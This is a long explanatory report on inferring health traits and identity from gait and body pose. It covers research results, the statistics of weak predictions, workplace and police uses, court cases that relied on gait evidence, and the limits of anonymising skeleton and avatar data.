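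The team first trained a network, without any health information, to fill in the gaps in 30-second recordings with about 70 percent of the data hidden. To do this, the network had to learn how the parts of a body move together. The trained network then turned each recording into 1,024 numbers, which the team used to train a separate, simpler model for each health characteristic. They tested each model on people whose health data it had not seen and averaged the predictions from the different tasks.

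The table shows how closely predictions from these learned features correlate with true values, compared with predictions from conventional gait measurements, such as stride length, combined with height. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Visceral fat is the fat around the internal organs.

| Characteristic | Conventional measurements | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
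| Age, men | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Age, women | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Visceral fat, men | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Visceral fat, women | 0.47 | 0.80 |

For body mass index, the correlation was 0.88 in men and 0.90 in women. Given one man and one woman at random, the model could also tell which was which about 99 percent of the time.

An observer can see much of this without software. The team scaled every skeleton to the same overall size, but scaling preserves proportions such as hip width relative to leg length, and a depth camera may also place a heavier person's joints differently. The 1,024 numbers therefore probably describe build as well as movement.

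Other predictions concern things most people would expect to keep private. Öz reports that movement predicted liver stiffness, a sign of scarring, as accurately as liver blood tests did. It also predicted measures of sleep apnoea and how much participants had slept the previous night. Gabet and colleagues found that movement improved predictions of depression and antidepressant use in both sexes, even after accounting for age, BMI and visceral fat. In women, it also improved predictions of irritable bowel syndrome, gynaecological conditions and the use of iron supplements.

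Hiding the legs might not hide all of this. When the team removed groups of joints from the treadmill recordings, the legs mattered most for nine of 12 body systems, but the torso mattered most for sleep and lifestyle.

### From an association to one person

A statistically significant association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be very weak. With 3,414 people, a correlation of about 0.04 can be enough. If a characteristic varies across the population with standard deviation s, and a model's predictions have correlation r with the true values, the errors have a standard deviation of roughly

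s · √(1 − r²).

With a correlation of 0.04, the model's errors are less than 0.1 percent smaller than if it guessed the average for everyone. The total of 1,887 associations counts weak relationships like this one the same as strong ones such as BMI.

Even the strong correlations leave room for error. Ages in the study had a standard deviation of 10.1 years, so a correlation of 0.69 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 7.3 years. Someone the model estimates to be 50 could easily be 40 or 60. For women's BMI, the corresponding error is about 1.8 units, or 5 kg for a woman 165 cm tall.

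Many of the associations also come from age and build. In men, movement alone significantly predicted 1,098 characteristics, but it improved predictions of only 697 when the model already had age, BMI, visceral fat and height. In women, the numbers were 1,205 and 611. The lower counts may still be too high, because the team compared scores with and without movement across 15 random divisions of the same people. With this overlap, even a tiny improvement can look statistically reliable.

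Diagnosis is harder still when an illness is uncommon. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a condition, and a model flags 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 people with the condition and 190 without it, so about five in six flags are false alarms. Gabet told Öz that medical use would first require clinical studies showing a clear separation between groups and few false alarms.

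An employer could use the same model to discriminate without any such study, even if its predictions are too weak for a doctor to use. If all 1,000 people applied for jobs and the employer rejected everyone the model flagged, the share with the condition among the remaining applicants would fall from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. The employer would also reject 190 healthy people, but might accept that when there are plenty of applicants.

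### Ordinary cameras

Gabet and colleagues describe their main test as equivalent to "predicting a person's health profile solely from filming them as they walk". The description overstates how closely the test resembles surveillance. The participants were volunteers who followed instructions in front of a depth camera in a controlled setting, while a street camera might see someone for a few seconds, partly hidden and in a coat. Only some of the tasks involved walking. The most informative single task for age, treadmill walking at 3 km/h, gave a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for all the tasks together.

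The team leaves ordinary 2D video to future work and expects adapting the model to other cameras to take considerable effort. It has not yet tested the model on other populations. Most participants were Ashkenazi Jews living in Israel, and the study excluded people who were severely ill at enrollment. The company that makes the recording system co-authored the research.

Researchers have analysed ordinary video for narrower medical purposes. The review *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (2026) cites single-camera studies of gait in Parkinson's disease and after a stroke. One study it cites used simulated gait problems, which may be easier to detect than the early signs of a real illness. *3D pose estimation for scalable remote gait kinematics assessment* reports that software detected reduced bending of the hip and knee without body markers,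 and suggests monitoring patients outside the clinic. These studies looked for known signs of known problems, so they are weak evidence that an ordinary camera could reveal someone's liver health or medication.

Developers may not need data from thousands of patients to build such models. IBM Research's *From simulated steps to real-world care* describes GaitFM, a model that analyses gait in video from one camera. Its developers simulate ways of walking, including those of people with rare conditions, and then adjust the model with small sets of clinical data. They present this as a way to make diagnosis fairer for patients who are poorly represented in medical data. The same method would also make it cheaper for a company with no medical role to screen for these conditions.

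### Emotion and intent

The depression results do not show that software can infer a momentary mood, such as anger or fear, from how someone walks. One of the measures that Gabet and colleagues used adds up participants' answers about the past two weeks, including how often they felt tired. Antidepressants can also affect movement, so a model may detect the medication rather than the depression. In either case, a manager could learn something about an employee's health that they should not know.

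To train a model to recognise momentary emotions, a developer could ask actors to walk as if they were sad, or ask viewers to judge how people in videos feel. The first method teaches the model how actors perform sadness, and the second teaches it how sadness looks to viewers. A model could match either set of labels accurately and still miss a sad person who is hiding it, or mistake a sore back for sadness. The problem is especially serious at work and in schools, where EU law restricts emotion inference.

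Intent is harder to label because it may never lead to an act. If a shop trains a model on the people its guards have stopped, the model learns whom the guards tend to stop. It may then flag the same kinds of people, and the shop can add any resulting stops to the training data as if they confirmed the first ones. People who move differently because of a tremor, a limp or an artificial leg are at particular risk if the training data contains few people like them.

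### Workers, shoppers, pupils and prisoners

Injury prevention is one of the main arguments for monitoring workers' poses. Ergonomists have long scored postures by eye. RULA, a scoring sheet from 1993, gives an upper arm two points when raised 20 to 45 degrees, three points from 45 to 90 degrees, and four above 90. Software can apply such rules to every frame of a video, which no human observer could do, and find problems such as a shelf that makes everyone reach too high.

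Small pose errors can change these scores. If software misplaces an elbow by 5 cm relative to the shoulder, the angle of a 30 cm upper arm can change by more than nine degrees. An arm raised to 40 degrees might then receive three points instead of two. SAM 3D Body's average joint error on everyday video is about 5.5 cm, so errors of this size are realistic. Random errors partly cancel out when an employer averages thousands of lifts to redesign a workstation, but they matter more if a manager uses one clip to blame a worker for an injury.

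The same pose data shows how fast someone works and when they rest. An employer who installs cameras to protect workers' backs can later use them to set quotas. Preventing injuries rarely requires keeping individual records, which the software can delete, because averages for each workstation are usually enough to find the dangerous ones.

Fall detection has a clearer benefit for the person on camera, who may be unable to call for help. But continuous monitoring gives software many chances to be wrong. Suppose a care home uses software to classify the movements of each of its 50 residents every ten seconds. That makes 432,000 decisions a day, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 43 false alarms. Staff can resolve most of them by looking into the room, but they could also come to ignore the alarms, including those for real falls.

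A false alarm in a shop may lead a guard to follow or search an innocent customer. Movement alone is often ambiguous. Someone who slips a stolen item into a pocket moves much like someone putting away a phone, and a recovered skeleton does not show what either person is holding. Gait research in supermarkets does not help here, because it tests whether software can recognise the same shopper again, not whether it can detect theft.

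Recovering pupils' 3D bodies from classroom images is difficult because desks hide their legs and SAM 3D Body may model children's bodies poorly. Even perfect joint positions would not show whether a pupil looking down is bored or reading. If software gives teachers attention scores, pupils have a reason to sit in ways that score well, whether or not they are listening.

In a prison, software that notices a fight, a collapse or an attempt at self-harm could save a life. Prisoners are also the people least able to avoid the camera or challenge what it records. A false collapse alert leads to a welfare check, but a false aggression alert could lead to punishment. Software that detects one accurately may not detect the other accurately, so a prison would need to measure each type of alert separately in its own cells.

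### Skeletons without faces

Vendors of pose monitoring often argue that skeleton data is private because it shows no face, and this is partly true. A skeleton also leaves out skin, clothing, possessions and the room, so a care home resident may reasonably prefer to be recorded in the bathroom as a stick figure rather than on video. Zheng and colleagues withheld their supermarket video for a similar reason.

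The Weizmann results undermine the argument in two ways. First, the predictions of sex, age, body fat and illness all came from skeletons, so removing the face did not remove the sensitive information. Second, the skeletons were distinctive. Gabet and colleagues compared the learned features of different strides using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The first and last strides of one session averaged 0.86. Strides from the same person's separate visits averaged 0.42 among the 100 people who returned, while strides from different people averaged close to zero. The sessions used the same kind of camera and the same tasks, so people would probably be harder to tell apart in everyday footage. Even so, MHRGait usually identified the right person outdoors from joint angles alone.

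Linking a recovered body to a name requires further information, but a workplace often has it already. If only one person operates a machine on the night shift, a skeleton detected at that machine during the shift identifies the operator.

The argument also depends on what happens to the video. Software needs the full image to recover a skeleton from an ordinary camera. If the camera sends video to a server for conversion, the operator has pictures of faces until someone deletes them. Converting the video inside the camera is safer, provided nobody can switch the video back on.

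### What makes monitoring covert

Gabet and colleagues hope that movement analysis could become a passive form of screening on ordinary cameras, with almost no extra hardware cost. Unlike a blood test, which requires a needle and usually the patient's agreement, it does not require the person to touch anything, look at the camera or stop walking. The same features that make it attractive in a clinic would make it difficult to notice elsewhere.

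A distant camera can be hard to notice. The BRIAR programme tested recognition from up to a kilometre away, but it did not test predictions about health. Those predictions would probably fail at shorter distances than recognition does if they depend on small movements hidden by blur and turbulence.

A person filmed walking through a station five years ago could not have objected to or avoided an analysis that nobody had yet invented. The fastest recovery software can process such footage in a small fraction of the time it takes to play. Deleting the video does not solve the problem if the operator keeps the poses. At four bytes per number, 30 seconds of the Weizmann skeletons would take up less than 0.3 megabytes, so an operator could easily store them until a better model was available.

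### Sensing bodies with Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi can monitor people without a camera, because a body changes the radio signals that pass through and around it. Many devices regularly send their router a description of the signal they receive, and *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) notes that a nearby eavesdropper can capture these unencrypted reports. Todt and colleagues used them to identify 161 people by their walk with 99.5 percent accuracy, but the system had already learned from other walks by the same people in the same room. When they trained it on signals from one position and tested it on signals from others, accuracy fell below 5 percent. *WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) also reports competitive results for re-identification on a public Wi-Fi dataset. Cheap equipment works poorly when several people are present. In *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors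 Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) tried six ways of separating the signals of up to ten people and concluded that the hardware was a greater limit than the algorithm. Researchers can also recover 3D poses from Wi-Fi, but *RePos* (2026) explains that the signal changes sharply with the shape of the room, the furniture and the position of the equipment. A camera records the body's appearance directly, so one mesh-recovery model can process video from many places, including footage recorded years earlier. Wi-Fi, however, works in the dark and through some walls, where people have no reason to think they are being watched.

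## Where body and gait recognition has been used

No public source confirms that police have identified someone by recovering a 3D body from a single ordinary camera. The nearest known case is a murder investigation in an unnamed EU country, and the only account of it comes from the company that analysed the footage. Police and courts have used other ways of recognising people without relying on their faces. American officers search video by clothing and build, Chinese police have tried software that compares silhouettes, and experts in several countries have compared people's gaits by eye for court cases.

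News reports tend to call most of this "gait analysis", whether a neural network or a podiatrist made the comparison. The table separates the main cases.

| Case or product | Basis of the comparison | Result | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder case, EU country | Software with 3D reconstruction | Court accepted a report as evidence | The vendor |
| Watrix, China | Software using silhouettes | Police trials in three cities | Mainly the vendor |
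| Nagpur, India | Gait analysis with unnamed "AI tools" | An arrest | Police |
| Veritone Track, US | Software using build, hair and clothing | Use in unnamed cases | The vendor, through journalists |
| Murder trial, Belfast | A human expert | "Limited support" for a match | Court documents |
| Pipe-bomb accusation, US | Software and an unnamed analyst | Accusation retracted | News reports and a lawsuit |

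The evidence is best for human experts, because courts have examined their methods in public, and thinnest for 3D reconstruction.

### A 3D reconstruction in a murder case

Two night-vision cameras filmed the killing in an EU murder case from about 30 metres away, and the gunman's face covered only ten by five pixels. Police had two suspects and asked Cursor Insight, a company that began by analysing handwriting and cursor movements, to help determine which of them had fired. According to Biometric Update's *Gait, body structure biometrics accepted as court evidence in EU murder case*, the company can use more than 150 measurements of a person's body and movement in a laboratory, but it could use only 31 here because the footage was poor. Thirty pointed to the same suspect, and one did not distinguish between the two. A court accepted the company's report as evidence, and the case was heading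 to trial when the article appeared.

In Forensic Focus' *Tamas Zelczer, CEO, Cursor Insight*, Zelczer says the company builds "3D digital twins" of people on video that are potentially accurate to within millimetres. That precision is hard to believe for this footage, because the gunman was only about 120 pixels tall. If he stood 180 cm, each pixel covered 15 mm of his body. Zelczer does not explain how the software builds the twins, so it is unclear whether they involve human mesh recovery. The reconstruction also may not have been monocular, since there were two cameras.

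Body measurements are correlated, so the agreement of all 30 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A suspect who was closer to the gunman's height would probably match better on many of the other measurements too. If each measurement were an independent coin toss, all 30 would agree about once in 537 million tries. The comparison also had only two candidates, so it could show which suspect resembled the gunman more, but not whether someone else resembled him more than either.

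The company's marketing manager told Biometric Update that its technology has an equal error rate below 0.1 percent. He also gave a rate of 1.7 percent for a single step, and an accuracy of "around 99 percent" for several steps with only 30 measurements. The conditions for the last figure are closest to those of the murder case, and its error rate is about ten times the 0.1 percent he first cited. The company says it has discussed its technology with police in North America, Australia and South America, which shows that police are interested but not that they have used it.

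A South Korean police research programme funded *Quantifying 3D Gait Reconstruction With a Single Camera* (Lee, Phan and Koo, 2018). The researchers recorded 30 volunteers with motion capture, generated the views a single camera would have had of them, and reconstructed their posture in 3D. Side views were the most useful, and accuracy improved as the camera moved higher. The researchers marked the joints by hand and did not report how often the method identified people correctly, so it was some way from being usable by detectives.

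### Gait software in Chinese policing

Watrix, a Beijing company, supplies the best-known gait recognition system in Chinese policing. Best Practice AI quotes an Associated Press report that police were already using the software on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai in 2018. The software extracts a person's silhouette from video and models how it moves, so it is closer to the silhouette recognisers that researchers test on Gait3D than to human mesh recovery.

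In South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix* (2019), Watrix's chief executive said that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had run trials of its software, that the company was helping them track suspects from a robbery scene, and that a new version could analyse live video from an entire large city. Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round* also reports the company's claims of a 50-metre range and an accuracy of up to 96 percent. The accuracy figure means little without the gallery size and recording conditions, since silhouette methods that do well in a laboratory can fail in a supermarket.

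It is unclear whether police still use Watrix. The newest story listed on *Watrix Technology*, the trade publication Biometric Update's page about the company, dates from February 2019. Officials were still interested in the technology in September 2023, when Beijing asked for comments on the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Gait retrieval technical requirements for public video and image*, a draft standard for searching public video by gait. The draft suggests that the city expected someone to buy these systems, but it does not show that anyone did.

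*Deep learning-based gait recognition methods and its applications in civil aviation security* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes gait recognition as having considerable potential for helping to identify suspects and for automated warnings at airports. Two of its four authors have posts at China's criminal police university, and Shen is also attached to a laboratory of the Ministry of Public Security. People in those positions would probably know if airports already relied on the technology, though they might not be free to publish it.

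### Arrests and re-enactments in India

On 16 October 2026, a man entered the home of an 82-year-old woman in Nagpur, in central India, beat her with a wooden rod and fled. Police arrested a 35-year-old man within four days. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reports that officers examined footage from more than 80 cameras and identified him by his walk, with the help of "AI tools and technical data". Police say they have linked him to five other cases and that he often changed his clothes or disguise to avoid recognition.

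The account is plausible, because gait recognition would be useful against someone who keeps changing clothes. But the newspaper does not name the software or say what it did. The software may have compared the attacker's walk with a stored recording of the suspect, or only followed a similar figure from camera to camera while officers judged the walk themselves. "Technical data" could include phone records, which might have identified him without gait analysis. The newspaper also does not say how many other people the search flagged.

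In other Indian cases, police staged a walk to compare with camera footage. In June 2026, a man fell to his death from Lohagad Fort, near Pune, and police accused his fiancée and another man of murder. Both deny it. Cameras at the fort had filmed someone in a hoodie, sunglasses and a mask. Police planned to film the male suspect walking in a similar hoodie, according to Free Press Journal's *What is Gait Analysis?*. Deccan Chronicle's *Pune Police Rely On Gait Analysis To Link Co-Accused* (2026) describes a re-enactment at the fort.

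Biometric Update's *Indian police turn to gait biometrics in high-profile murder investigation* describes the comparison of the suspect's walk with the footage as biometrics, but it does not mention any recognition software. Dressing the suspect like the hooded person filmed at the fort makes their movements easier to compare, because the clothes hide the same parts of the body. It also makes them look more alike, even if they are different people. A suspect who knows why police are filming may also walk differently.

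In 2025, a court in Kolkata allowed a similar test on four men accused of a gang rape. A police officer quoted in Deccan Herald's *Kolkata law college gangrape* described it as "basically observing and analysing their walking pattern".

In 2022, a Mumbai court sentenced a man to death for rape and murder after a trial in which prosecutors used a gait comparison. The officer who led the investigation said in Free Press Journal's *Sakinaka rape-cum-murder case* that the comparison had proved the man's involvement "beyond doubt". According to The Proof of Guilt (2022), an Indian legal blog, the expert who made the comparison was a chemical analyst from a state forensic laboratory. The analyst compared footage of the crime scene with a video of the accused walking through a re-creation of it. In a Delhi case from 2018, a court disregarded a private organisation's gait analysis because someone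 might have tampered with the footage.

### Searching video by build and clothing

American police have a commercial tool called Track, sold by the video analytics company Veritone, that finds people by appearance and does not need a 3D reconstruction of the body. An investigator chooses attributes such as body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and Track finds people who match. It can also assemble a timeline of one person's movements across different cameras.

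MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reports that Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using it for criminal investigations in August 2024. Customers can add footage from police body cameras, drones, YouTube and members of the public. In May 2025, Track worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive expected it to run on live video within a year. He described the idea behind it as "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist".

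Veritone says Track uses no biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. That claim is easier to defend for clothing than for body size, which a person can't readily change. But clothing can also work much like a biometric while a person keeps wearing it. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter will have the same profile every day.

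The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police can't use Track to follow people by skin colour. A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that users can't search by skin colour, but that the algorithm does use skin tone to tell people apart. If police search for a tall man in a red jacket, Track could therefore rely partly on his skin tone to follow him from one camera to the next.

San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all police use of face recognition, and Maine and Montana sharply restrict it. The Marshall Project describes tools like Veritone's Track as a way around such rules. Veritone has public-sector clients in California, but MIT Technology Review could not determine whether any work where face recognition is banned. The company said that several ongoing cases included evidence from Track but would not name them. Without those cases or a published error rate, outsiders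 cannot tell how often Track follows the wrong person.

### Experts who compare walks by eye

British courts have heard gait evidence since a trial at the Old Bailey in 2000. An expert studies footage of an offender and footage of a suspect, records the features of each walk and judges how closely they match. In *The Queen v Raymond O'Neill*, a Belfast murder trial, the judge, Scoffield (2022), described the method in detail when explaining why the jury could hear such evidence.

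In August 2015, a neighbour's camera filmed a man with a coat pulled over his face entering the home of Jennifer Dornan, who died there of stab wounds. Prosecutors asked Nadia Asgeirsdottir, a forensic gait analyst, to compare the man's walk with that of the suspect, O'Neill, in other footage. She used a spreadsheet called the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool to record which features appeared in each video, how marked they were and whether they occurred on every step. Analysts generally look for at least three steps with each foot. She concluded that gait gave "limited support" to the claim that both videos showed the same man, the lowest level of support on her scale. She wrote that this conclusion did not rest on any statistical calculation.

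The defence relied on *Forensic Gait Analysis: A Primer for Courts*, which the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published in 2017 to help judges assess scientific evidence. The forensic anthropologist Sue Black and the judge Mark Wall led the work (Royal Society, *Courtroom science primers launched today*, 2017). The primer calls the scientific support for the field "extremely limited". It found no evidence that gait, as far as analysts can measure it, is unique. It also found no credible database of how common particular gait features are, no verified error rates, and no published studies that tested analysts on cases with known answers. It says there is even less evidence for using gait to rule someone out, because people walk differently on different occasions.

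Asgeirsdottir replied that practitioners had since adopted a standard method and a code of practice. She accepted that gait can't identify someone from the general population and that no database yet showed how common each feature is. Without one, an analyst who finds ten shared features can't say whether one man in five has them or one in 5,000.

Scoffield nevertheless admitted the evidence. The legal test was whether gait analysis forms a sufficiently organised or recognised body of knowledge, not whether this expert's opinion was right. Scoffield found that it did, partly because earlier courts had accepted it. Their acceptance is good evidence that gait analysis is recognised, but not that it is accurate, since those courts did not have error rates either. The defence had called no expert to challenge Asgeirsdottir, and the judge warned the jury about the limits of her method.

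The jury convicted O'Neill in April 2022. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Dismisses Appeal by Raymond O'Neill* (2025), the Court of Appeal rejected the challenge to the gait evidence and upheld the conviction. The verdict is a poor test of the accuracy of gait analysis, because the prosecution had much other evidence. O'Neill owned a coat like the killer's, and nobody saw his coat again after that day. A witness also said she had heard him confess to killing someone.

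Courts elsewhere have also treated gait as supporting evidence, when they have accepted it at all. In Canada's first such case, *R v Aitken*, a podiatrist compared the walks and the jury convicted the defendant of murder. According to an RCMP interview with the podiatrist, the conviction survived appeals. In 2020, an Australian judge excluded gait evidence in *R v Crupi* because the witness was not an expert. The judge also worried that jurors would give too much weight to the witness's description of two walks as "remarkably similar".

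The English Court of Appeal accepted gait evidence in *R v Otway* in 2011 because an expert could point out the features for jurors to see for themselves. Recognition software would have trouble meeting that condition if its evidence were a distance between two lists of several hundred numbers. Letting jurors judge for themselves is also risky, since *The identification of individuals by observational gait analysis* (2019) suggests that lay people who identify someone by gait are likely to be more confident than experienced analysts.

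### The pipe-bomb accusation

On the night of 5 January 2021, someone left pipe bombs outside the Republican and Democratic party headquarters in Washington. The bombs did not explode, and the FBI spent almost five years looking for the person responsible. On 8 November 2025, the Blaze, a conservative news outlet, accused a former US Capitol Police officer of leaving the bombs.

The Blaze's main evidence for naming a suspect in the Jan. 6 pipe bomb case was her walk. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* reports that the Blaze consulted an unnamed forensic analyst, cited a software analysis, and described her walk and the bomber's as a 94 to 98 percent match. The comparison used surveillance footage that neither the FBI nor the Blaze had published, so outsiders could not repeat it. The American Bar Association had warned in 2023 that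 gait analysis can corroborate other evidence but can't identify a suspect by itself.

Within days, CBS News reported that the former officer had a video showing her at home when the bombs were planted. On 4 December, the FBI announced the arrest of a man from Virginia. He has reportedly confessed, though his lawyers argue that he is innocent. The Blaze retracted its article but said that its sources stood by their information. It later dismissed the lead reporter, who also stands by the story.

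In 2026, the former officer sued the Blaze and the two reporters for defamation. The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* sets out her account, which no court has yet tested. She says the lead reporter shared his theory with staff of the Director of National Intelligence before publication. On 6 November, two days before the article appeared, FBI agents questioned her at work about "online chatter", and her employer put her on leave. She says agents then searched her home with guns drawn, using bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter, and gave her a polygraph test that ended in the early hours of the next morning. The FBI declined to comment. She returned to work a few weeks later, after showing prosecutors the video.

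The Blaze's lawyer calls the suit meritless and says that US free-speech law protects the article. According to Law & Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell*, he also points out that she was a "person of interest" before the article appeared and says that she failed the polygraph. CBS News reported that the Blaze had tipped off intelligence officials, who then wrote a classified memo naming her, so she may have become a person of interest because of the gait comparison rather than on independent grounds. The case is before Rossie Alston, a federal judge in Virginia, and public coverage has not reported a ruling on her claims.

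### Why a 94 percent match is not a 94 percent chance

The 94 percent match is a similarity score, not a 94 percent chance that the former officer planted the bombs. The score shows how close two sets of measurements are on a scale that the software's developers chose, and on some scales almost everyone is close to everyone else.

One common scale is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers, a and b:

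similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose software measures how far a person's knee bends at five moments in a stride. One person's knee bends by 5, 18, 8, 40 and 60 degrees, and a stranger's by 8, 14, 5, 45 and 55. Their similarity is 0.993 because nearly everyone's knees bend and straighten in the same order. Strangers' similarity scores averaged close to zero with the Weizmann gait features, so a score of 0.42 with those features could be much better evidence of a match than 0.99 with the knee measurements.

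The useful comparison is between two rates. Let h be the share of same-person comparisons that score at least 94 percent, and f the share of comparisons between strangers that do. If one of N people planted the bombs and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that a person with such a score is the bomber is

h / (h + f · (N − 1)).

The table shows the result for 10,000 possible bombers and h = 0.9.

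| Strangers who score at least 94% | Expected number of innocent people with such a score | Chance that a person with such a score is the bomber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The same score can thus be nearly worthless or quite strong evidence. To find out which, a developer would have to score many pairs of strangers, filmed in conditions like those of the disputed footage, and count how many reach 94 percent. That count would change if the people wore bulky clothes or the camera recorded fewer frames per second. Forensic researchers have worked on this problem for years, including Bouchrika, Goffredo and colleagues (2011), who studied how much confidence a match between two gait measurements deserves in *On Using Gait in Forensic Biometrics*.

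As in the watch-list example, the number of candidates matters as much as the software. With only two suspects, one of whom must be guilty, a stranger rate of 1 in 100 would give a 99 percent chance that the matching suspect is guilty, instead of 0.9 percent, so Cursor Insight had a much easier question to answer than the Blaze did. Other evidence also changes the odds, and a genuine video of the suspect at home at the time would outweigh any score in the table.

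The way the Blaze found its suspect made the match even weaker evidence. The lead reporter told the New York Times that he was looking at "two people that I had seen on video with a similar gait". Someone chosen because her walk looks similar is likely to get a high similarity score, whether or not she is guilty. If 1 in 100 strangers would score at least 94 percent, a person who looked through videos of 200 innocent people would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one who did.

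## Whether body data can be made anonymous

Hospitals, researchers and companies that record people often want to share the recordings without revealing who is in them. They can blur faces, replace each person with a computer-generated body, publish only skeletons, or change the movement. Each method removes some identifying information but usually makes the recording less useful. In experiments so far, software could still identify people more often than by chance when the method kept the movement recognisable.

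### What the attacker knows

Suppose an app cuts every face picture into squares and rearranges the squares the same way each time. Face recognition software trained on ordinary pictures will fail on the result. But anyone who puts labelled pictures through the app can train new software to recognise the scrambled faces.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that most tests of anonymisation assume too weak an attacker. They tried several ways of altering walking recordings of 57 people. An unaware attacker, whose software had learned only from unaltered recordings, did no better than guessing against any of these methods. Against an informed attacker, who trained on altered recordings, only heavy random noise kept accuracy near that level.

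### Blurring the face

The same study tested face blurring on photographs of 1,000 people. Most recognition programs identified fewer than 30 percent of the heavily blurred pictures, but one that the researchers had retrained from scratch on blurred faces identified more than 60 percent. Covering the eyes with a black strip hid identities somewhat better, though the retrained program still identified over 30 percent.

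Even a perfect face blur would leave the body visible, and HMID and FarSight can often shortlist the right person without a usable face. Blurring also removes facial expressions, which neurologists examine and signed languages use for grammar.

### Replacing the person with an avatar

Human mesh recovery offers a more thorough defence. Software can recover a person's pose in every frame, discard the shape parameters, and draw the same neutral body in every video. This removes the face, skin, clothes and build. It also loses anything the person was holding or touching.

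The avatar has to keep the pose parameters, because they show what the person did. MHRGait identifies people from those same parameters, so the software that hides a person's appearance also produces the input for a gait recogniser.

In *Pantomime*, Hanisch, Todt and Strufe (2026) measured how accurately people can be identified from each group of parameters in a recovered body. They fitted SMPL bodies to motion recordings, set all but one group of parameters at a time to zero, and trained a recogniser on the remaining group. Random guessing would identify the right person about 2 percent of the time.

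| Information kept | 57 people, normal walking | 50 people, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations | 100% | 26% |
| Body shape | 46% | 60% |
| Direction the body faces | 94% | 19% |
| Position in the room | 51% | 40% |

The first row is in effect a test of the avatar defence against an informed attacker, since everyone has the same body and only the pose differs. The perfect score comes from very favourable conditions, in which laboratory cameras tracked markers on each walker's body and the researchers trimmed every clip to a single stride. The other recordings came from less accurate body-worn sensors and mixed several kinds of walking with standing up and sitting down.

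Avatars made from ordinary video may reveal less than the laboratory result suggests. In a third dataset, with SMPL bodies recovered from camera recordings of 55 people, the recogniser identified the person in only 26 percent of clips from unaltered joint positions. But that dataset is meant for action recognition, so it is not a fair test of gait either.

The choice of fitting software also affects the scores. A second method, which relies more on a learned model of how people usually move, lowered the pose-only scores from 100 to 47 percent and from 26 to 18 percent, probably by making unusual movements look more typical. This protects people's privacy, but it would also hide irregularities a doctor might be looking for.

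#### Avatars in virtual reality

Virtual-reality players already appear to one another as avatars. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) examined recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The recordings tracked the position and orientation of the headset and two hand controllers, and logged the blocks and how the player hit them. The files also included device information and game settings, but the researchers did not use these to identify anyone.

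For each sliced block, the researchers summarised the second before and the second after the cut, along with details such as the block's position and the angle of the cut. They trained software on five minutes of play per person and tested it on separate sessions, nearly always from other days. It picked the right player out of 55,541 in 94.3 percent of cases from 100 seconds of play, 73.2 percent from ten seconds, and 48.5 percent from two seconds.

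Body size partly explains how the software could identify players. The eight most informative features mainly reflect how high a player's head is and how far their arms reach. According to Nair and colleagues, these features provide about 12 bits of information, enough to single out one player among roughly 4,000. Picking one out of 55,541 takes almost 16 bits, so the software also needed movement, which contributed 73.9 percent of the information the model used. Fixed measurements contributed 22.9 percent.

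The game makes identification easier than it would be elsewhere, because everyone responds to similar prompts and many players practise for hours. Players with at least 100 recordings were identifiable more than 99.5 percent of the time, while those with five or fewer were much harder to identify. The search was also closed-set, meaning that every player to be identified was already among the known players. Nair and colleagues did not test a defence, but their result shows why changing an avatar's appearance does not protect a player's identity. If the game sends the original head and hand positions to other players' devices, those positions can still identify the player.

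### Keeping only a skeleton

Publishing only joint positions, without the body surface, still reveals a person's proportions through the distances between joints. In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022) tested which part of a skeleton identifies a person by removing one feature at a time and retraining the recogniser. They used the same 57 walkers as the two studies above.

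No single body part mattered most in these tests. People were identified from their legs alone 100 percent of the time, from everything except their legs 97 percent of the time, and from their head alone in more than half of cases. Removing all movement and keeping only each person's average pose gave 91 percent accuracy. Keeping only the changes from one frame to the next did not reduce accuracy.

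This redundancy makes a skeleton hard to anonymise, because the rest of the body carries much the same information as whatever a defence removes. Coarsely rounding the joint positions reduced identification to 77 percent, but software could still tell a walker's sex 91 percent of the time. Subtracting each joint's main path and then averaging the poses lowered identification further, to 45 percent, but the first step alone made the walk look unnatural to viewers.

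These figures are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. All the walkers were young adults. The study also did not compare recordings from different sessions, so the exact placement of the markers on each body could have helped the recogniser.

Skeletons from a cheaper depth camera can also be used to identify people. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recogniser correctly identified people from a group of 40 in 75.4 percent of cases when its training and test recordings came from different camera angles.

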